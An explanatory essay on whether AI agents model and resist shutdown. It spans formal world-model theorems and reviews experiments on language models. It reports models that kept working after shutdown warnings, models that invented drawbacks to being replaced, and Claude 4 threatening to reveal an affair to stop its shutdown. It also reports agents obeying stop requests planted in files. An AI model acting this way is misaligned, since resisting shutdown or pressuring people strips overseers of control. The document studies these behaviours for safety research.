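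A model of this kind is meant to be *value-equivalent*. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it correctly predicts how each policy would update each function over a given number of steps. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses this idea to explain MuZero's training. A value-equivalent model may be wrong about almost everything else, including what the agent will see.

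Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while working and nothing while switched off or standing idle in a corner. If we only consider policies that keep the idle robot in its corner, being off and being idle are both worth 0, so a value-equivalent model can use a single state for both. If we add a policy that sends the idle robot back to work, with γ = 0.99, being idle is worth 99 under that policy and being off is still worth 0, so the model needs two states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the set of acceptable models shrinks as we add policies and value functions, until only the true model remains.

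This kind of training therefore adds a missing shutdown state to the model if shutdown occurs in the data and reduces the reward that follows. The floor-plan robot's fixed encoding ruled this out, but MuZero can learn a new distinction from any trace of the button in its observations. The same training can also remove shutdown from the model, even when the data contain it. If the program labels presses as truncations, a press doesn't change the target values, so training doesn't push MuZero to represent it. Dreamer would still have to represent the lamp. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that models may represent different parts of the world depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

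Even when shutdown affects reward, the model may predict it badly for behaviour the agent rarely tries. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then used each agent's model to estimate the value of various policies. The estimates were less accurate for policies that differed more from the ones that had gathered the data. An agent that has never disabled its stop button may therefore have a poor model of what would happen if it did.

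MuZero's search partly compensates for errors in its learned model by favouring actions that its policy network already rates highly, where He and colleagues found the model to be more accurate. The search would therefore probably seldom evaluate disabling a stop button. This protection would depend on the policy network's learned ratings, though, and random exploration during further training could change them.

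### Changes that a competent agent must handle

Whether Dreamer or MuZero learns about shutdown depends on its design and its data. According to a group of theorems, any agent that performs well in enough situations must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its internal design. If these theorems covered shutdown, every sufficiently capable agent would have to include it in its model.

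*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that must cope with changes in their environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and so what would happen if somebody intervened on one of them. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the environment. It must do well after every *local intervention*, such as fixing a variable at some value, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It knows which change has taken place but cannot practise in the changed environment.

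For almost all such tasks, an optimal agent's choices are enough to recover the complete causal model of the variables that affect utility. If the agent's expected utility can be up to δ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links.

An example with a switch shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Each evening, a scheduling program decides whether to promise a delivery for the next day. A promise that the delivery robot keeps earns 1, a broken promise costs 1, and making no promise earns 0. On a fraction p of days, somebody switches the robot off. The program should make the promise if the robot is more likely than not to be running. Now we tell the program that, with probability q, we will switch the robot off tomorrow ourselves, and otherwise we will leave matters alone.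 Suppose the program stops making promises when q passes 0.375. If it is optimal, the chance that the robot is running must be exactly ½ at that point, so

(1 − 0.375)(1 − p) = ½

and p = 0.2. We have learned the program's estimate of the risk without looking inside it. If the program may lose up to 0.1 by choosing wrongly, it could change its mind anywhere between a 45 and a 55 per cent chance that the robot is running. We then know only that p lies between 0.12 and 0.28. With a permitted loss of 0.01, the range narrows to between 0.192 and 0.208.

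A program that handles all these changes well must include the switch in its model. But it only forecasts what will happen to the switch, because the theorem requires that the agent's decision not influence utility through the environment. This excludes MDPs, including any problem in which the agent can press or disable its own button. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such problems and say the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. A later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims this extension in its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

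The theorem also covers only some kinds of change. Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the agent's own decision, so the agent need not handle a button that replaces its action with "stop". Their interventions also don't naturally include adding a new variable, so an agent could cope with every change to its old surroundings and know nothing about a stop button that somebody installs later. And because the theorem recovers only variables that affect utility, it doesn't show that an agent models a shutdown to which it is indifferent.

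### Goals that a competent agent must reach

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let the agent influence its environment. They start from an MDP without a reward function and give the agent goals instead. A simple goal is to bring about a certain state, either on the next step or eventually. A composite goal can string simple goals together or offer a choice, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth n of a goal is the largest number of simple goals that any one option requires the agent to complete in order.

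Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. The theorem then says that its policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, we give the agent either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. For example, to estimate the probability P that a door opens when a robot pushes it, we could ask the robot to make the door open either at most k times in n pushes or more than k times, and let it choose. It will pursue the alternative it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which its choice changes is close to nP.

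These goals can refer to any state, including being switched off, so the class of goals does include some that depend on shutdown. The difficulty lies in the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose a caretaker switches a robot off with probability P each time it crosses the hall, and later switches it on again. The theorem rules out a model in which this never happens only if the error bound is smaller than P itself. Rearranging the inequality gives

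n − 1 > 2(1 − P) / (P(1 − δ))

The smallest depths that satisfy it are:

| Probability of shutdown per crossing | Agent as good as possible (δ = 0) | Agent half as good (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 398 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 39,998 |

In the button problem with γ = 0.99, a risk of about 0.0001 was enough to make disabling the button worthwhile. The theorem guarantees that an agent has learned a risk this small only if it performs flawlessly on goals with 20,000 successive parts. This is a worst-case bound, so an agent with much less demanding goals may well have learned the risk anyway. But Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is suboptimal, or has goals of limited depth, need not learn some low-probability transitions.

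The choices of a *myopic* agent, which only has to reach goals on its next step, provably reveal nothing useful about individual probabilities. If such an agent always takes the corridor where shutdown is less likely, its choice shows which corridor is safer but not whether the risk there is one in a million or one in three.

Richens and colleagues recovered models from agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. This suggests that the method can work with imperfect agents, but the average error can be low even when a model has a serious omission. Each model contains 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If a model missed that an action in one state always leads to shutdown, and predicted another state instead, two of those probabilities would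 be wrong by 1 each, raising the average error by only 0.001.

The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other. An environment that contains ∅ violates this assumption because the agent can't leave ∅. The restriction seems hard to avoid with this method of proof. The agent has to return to the hall repeatedly before we can infer from its choices how often the caretaker stops it there, and a robot that never restarts can't do this. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death might explain why an animal has to succeed at a new task the first time, but their assumption excludes environments in which the animal can die.

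One could make the theorem apply by leaving out ∅ and judging the robot only on uninterrupted runs. The recovered model would then describe what happens given that the robot keeps running. A robot could do perfectly on this test without modeling the possibility of being switched off. AIXI's model has the same gap because AIXI learns only while it survives.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows what the agent's policy encodes, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Holtman's planner, for example, can correctly forecast a press of the stop button and still plan as if it would not be stopped. It would do badly at goals it must finish before the press, so it would fail the theorem's competence test, and its choices would not reveal what it can forecast. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate what an agent knows, and that examining its internal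 activations may reveal more.

They also describe a variant closer to what an overseer would want. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, even a wrong one, the same procedure recovers that model. An overseer could then compare it with the real environment and look for a missing route to shutdown. Presumably, though, the agent's model must also be communicating, and a model in which shutdown is unreachable is by definition not communicating. The procedure therefore offers no guarantee in the case where the overseer most needs one, though it could still reveal that an agent greatly underestimates the risk of a temporary shutdown.

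All of this assumes that the agent observes the whole state. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that observe only part of it. Partial observation matters for shutdown because an agent can seldom observe whether somebody is about to shut it down.

### How little one optimal policy reveals

Most agents pursue one objective, not every goal up to some depth. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals about the environment. They begin with complete ignorance, in which every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The agent observes the full state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. For any reward function that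 doesn't give every state the same reward, they prove that its optimal policy carries exactly

n log m

bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. (Here n is the number of states, not the depth of a goal, and the logarithm has base 2.)

The proof exchanges actions in much the same way as Turner and colleagues exchange rewards. For any two policies, it swaps the effects of their actions in every state where the policies differ. This turns each environment where one policy is optimal into one where the other is, so both are optimal equally often. Since there are mⁿ policies and ties almost never happen, learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the original set.

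A policy can be optimal while leaving nearly everything about the environment undetermined, because it contains so little information. With ten states and two actions, a policy that picks one action in each state can be written in ten bits. Specifying the environment takes 180 independent probabilities, because each of the 20 combinations of state and action has ten possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1.

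Permanent shutdown again falls outside the analysis. A state that the agent cannot leave requires some transition probabilities to be exactly 0, and the set of all such environments has probability zero under Harwood and colleagues' starting assumption. If we include ∅ anyway, then with discounted rewards the same argument gives (n − 1) log m bits, because all actions have the same effect in ∅ and we learn nothing from the agent's choice there. Harwood and colleagues leave error bounds for slightly suboptimal agents to future work.

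In the button problem, the agent has only two actions while the button works, so an observer who knows everything else about the problem can learn from its choice only whether p is above or below 1/9801. If the operators press the button with probability 0.01, an optimal agent disables it, so it can't be planning as if they will never press it. If the probability is 0.00005, the best policy is to leave the button alone, and an agent whose model omits shutdown makes the same choice as one that knows the exact risk.

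## Language-model agents, whose training text describes shutdown

A language model learns by predicting text, and people write about switching machines off in manuals, news reports, science fiction and AI safety research. The model can therefore learn about shutdown, including the permanent shutdown of other systems, before anyone has shut it down. The grid-world agent could learn about its button only from interruptions that it survived, and AIXI records nothing after a permanent shutdown.

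Training text teaches a language model about shutdown in general. If somebody is about to switch the model off during a particular task, it usually learns this from its prompt, the text it receives before and during its work. Until then, its situation is close to unreachable shutdown, because it has a concept of being off but no reason to think its current task leads there, though a single sentence in the prompt can give it one.

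The power-seeking theorems do not apply directly to language-model agents. Most of the theorems concern policies that are optimal for a fixed reward function, and nobody has shown that a language model trained to predict text, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks, maximises any fixed reward. Much of what the model pursues comes from the prompt and may change in the next conversation. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability result is closer to applying, since a new instruction can redirect the same model to a different outcome. But the result relies on counting permutations of parameters, and people don't choose instructions that way.

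Early evidence came from questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that larger models stated stronger preferences for preserving their goals. More training on human ratings of answers also increased the stated preference for avoiding shutdown. What a model writes about shutdown in a questionnaire may differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

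### Thirteen models and an unfinished task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models resist being shut down in *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025). Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026) puts the total at more than 100,000 trials.

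According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they told it that this instruction outranked every other.

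*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models were consistently more likely to resist shutdown when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. This happened even though developers generally intend the system prompt, which sets the terms of a conversation, to carry more weight than a user's message.

Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also points out that the experiment used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that the resistance came largely from one model. That last point is fair for the runs that included an instruction to comply, but in the runs without that instruction, three models from two companies behaved similarly.

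### Ambiguous instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models might have been unsure which instruction took precedence. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as complying only if its next step was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

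| Instructions and timing | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message partway through the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice and an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, but allowing shutdown takes precedence, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown message comes after the task | 100% |

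OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no advance notice and did not comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Both groups in the first two rows had read the shutdown message by the time they had to choose, so the rows don't compare a model that has been told about shutdown with one that hasn't. The second group was told earlier and was also instructed to allow it, so the difference between 7 and 84 per cent mixes two causes. The last row is more informative because the model has been told that shutdown is coming but has nothing left to finish, and it never resists. In this setting, being told about shutdown isn't enough to produce resistance unless the model also has work left to finish.

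Palisade's researchers agreed that an unfinished task explains much of the behaviour, and said they had never claimed to find a drive to survive. They disagreed about how much it proves when clearer instructions stop the resistance. They pointed out that a very similar instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested, and argued that with so many possible prompts, somebody can probably find one that removes any particular behaviour.

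Rajamanoharan and Nanda seem right about why the model resisted shutdown, but instrumental convergence never required a drive to survive. The agent in the button problem disabled the button without one. Their stronger point is that if a model resists shutdown only for the sake of a goal in its prompt, another sentence in the prompt may be enough to stop it. A goal that the model acquired in training might be harder to override, and this experiment doesn't test such a goal.

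### Sixty-three thousand requests to stop

A model might also resist because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each one short and inserted a request to stop. The model under test could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the digital signature that identifies the trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption.

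Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, which consists of real conversations with developers, the rate was 1.4 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also ran 300 tests per model on each of the first two sets without any way to check the request. In a further experiment they hid unauthorised requests in files and query results that the agent read, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

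| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

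With no check available, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and almost all the hidden ones, while Gemini obeyed most of both. Neither pattern is much evidence about a wish to keep running. Fable 5 may simply need more evidence before acting on unsigned messages, since it stopped every time when a check was available.

Doubt about whether the request is genuine doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the request, although such cases made up less than 1 per cent of all tests there. Kimi, for example, confirmed that a request was genuine and then asked for a delay because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. When warned that the token budget was nearly used up and told to stop, it wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was suspicion of the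 request (39 per cent of failures), followed by the importance of the task (22 per cent). Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish a model's real motivation. In many failures, the model gave no reason. In 77 per cent of the failures in runs without a check, the model neither postponed nor refused, and usually just carried on working.

The timing of the request had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, where models more often said they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it questioned fewer of the later requests. A simple preference for finishing the task would predict the rise on SWE-bench but not the fall on Terminal-Bench.

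These tests measure whether the model obeys when asked to stop. They give it no chance to tamper with a switch or discourage its operators from using one, and an agent that manipulated people into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, and gave average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks but 0.79 for SWE-chat. They gave transcripts of real use 0.81, so they rated the SWE-chat tests no more likely to be evaluations than real use.

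### Models told and not told

None of these results shows how models behave when they don't know about a coming shutdown. Palisade's reported rates are for models that had received the warning, and all of Biyani and colleagues' tests include a request to stop. To make the comparison, experimenters would keep the task and the shutdown mechanism, delete every mention of shutdown from the prompt, and count how often a model still interfered with the mechanism, perhaps while tidying up files. This would be the language-model version of setting p to zero in the button problem. If the model interfered just as often without the warning, the warning could not be the reason.

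Another approach tests whether a model's decision changes with its role when the facts stay the same. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) asked 23 models to decide whether a new system should replace an old one. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. Across 1,000 scenarios, most of the models decided according to their role rather than the merits more than 40 per cent of the time. As the system in use, they invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed as the candidate. The bias shrank when the models reasoned for longer or when the scenario described the successor as a continuation of the same system, and it grew when the two systems were rivals.

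A model has the same information in both roles, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the inconsistency. But a candidate that argues too eagerly for its own adoption would also produce this inconsistency. The measure may therefore reflect a general tendency to favour one's own side, which includes more than avoiding replacement.

A 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad also discusses, gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail although they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same aims, so an unfinished task cannot easily account for the behaviour.

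*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) nevertheless rates self-preservation as only "weakly plausible", based on this study and one other. In this study's scenario, a harmful act was the only way to protect the model's goal, and some models reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own. Both studies used artificial crises, so they can't show whether the models have a general incentive to preserve themselves or were responding to an unusually suggestive story.

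### What happens when developers filter the training text

If a warning in the prompt can cause a model to resist, developers might try to build one that doesn't understand the warning. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), an early proposal of this kind, argued that discussions of alignment make up only a tiny part of the available text, so a model would lose little without them. It also suggested adding plausible but subtly wrong material to mislead a misaligned system.

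*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a gap in knowledge holds for hazardous biology, so its results bear on shutdown only by analogy. The researchers drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set and about 9 per cent of the set for the final phase. In the final phase, a milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

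The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they judged each answer separately, but did somewhat better when they could compare the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Those defences suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. Even training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid one of them, circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anybody able to run a hundred steps could run more, and the main obstacle would be finding good text to train on.

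Putting the relevant information in the prompt, a much simpler change, closed the gap. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of research papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with information in the prompt.

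The most serious difficulty with filtering shutdown out of training text is that a model that can read and reason can still use what it learns about shutdown during a task. An operator's request to stop gives it such information, and in Lynch and colleagues' scenario the model worked out from emails that it was going to be shut down. One sentence can explain what shutdown means for a task, whereas a short message cannot supply the many details that technical biology depends on.

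Shutdown would also be harder to filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their method works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without such knowledge. The idea that somebody can turn a machine off appears almost everywhere. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), which includes resistance to shutdown among its target behaviours, lists 32 forbidden keywords for that behaviour, including "turn off", "deleted", "terminate" and "survival". A filter that removed every document containing two of these words would remove many appliance manuals, programming guides and medical texts, and could still miss a story that describes a robot's shutdown without using them.

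Adding false information doesn't easily solve this problem. O'Brien and colleagues added documents rewritten to contain incorrect biology, but these did little to suppress the models' knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

Later methods make gaps in a model's knowledge more durable or easier to control, though again for subjects other than shutdown. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that filtering individual tokens has a larger effect when training uses more computation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppress medical knowledge during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) stores knowledge of the Harry Potter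 books in a part of the model that developers can switch off. None of these methods addresses a model that reads the missing fact in its prompt.

### Piecing together a missing fact

Even without such a prompt, a model may infer what a filter has removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from other places. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single document revealed a city's identity. Afterwards, with no examples in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food.

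In other tasks, models worked out the bias of a coin from individual tosses and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all.

Inferring the possibility of shutdown would be easier. A model can do it if it knows that it runs on a computer, that computers need electricity and that companies retire old software, and no filter could remove all three facts from a useful model. Agents can now also reason in writing before they act, which the models in this experiment could not do. A capable agent would probably draw the conclusion once shutdown mattered to its task.

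If a model can infer a city's identity from scattered distances, it might also form an expectation of how AI systems behave from scattered stories about them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues later tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by removing most discussion of AI from a model's training text.

### The nearest attempt to filter out shutdown

No published study seems to have tried to remove a model's knowledge of shutdown itself by filtering or unlearning. Tice and colleagues' experiment comes closest. Their filter flagged about 9 per cent of the main training text, including general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. They then gave 4,174 questions to models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each question described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would serve many different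 goals.

On questions drawn from articles, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40 and 22 per cent. These figures combine all topics, so they don't show how much the filter changed answers about shutdown.

They also don't show that the filtered model lacked knowledge of shutdown. It kept a basic knowledge of AI, and any question about shutdown included the necessary facts. The filter probably changed what the model expected an AI system to do in such a situation. That is a change in disposition, which O'Brien and colleagues thought filtering might not reliably produce.

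Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues left the training text unfiltered and added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced similar choices and acted well. The rate of harmful choices fell to 9 per cent on the article questions and 6 per cent on the textbook questions, for which they had written no matching documents. After both models were trained to follow instructions and prompted to be helpful and harmless, the rate on the article questions was 9 per cent for this model and 34 per cent for the one trained without the added documents. However, the models were small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well in a long task.

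One practical reason to prefer models that know about shutdown is that a request to stop, like those in Biyani and colleagues' tests, works only if the agent recognises it and acts on it, whereas a switch that cuts the power works whether or not the agent understands it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the more general concern that a model may need to know about something to respond to it properly, for instance by refusing a dangerous request. An agent that has never learned what stopping means may leave the switch alone, but it may also keep working after it reads a request to stop.
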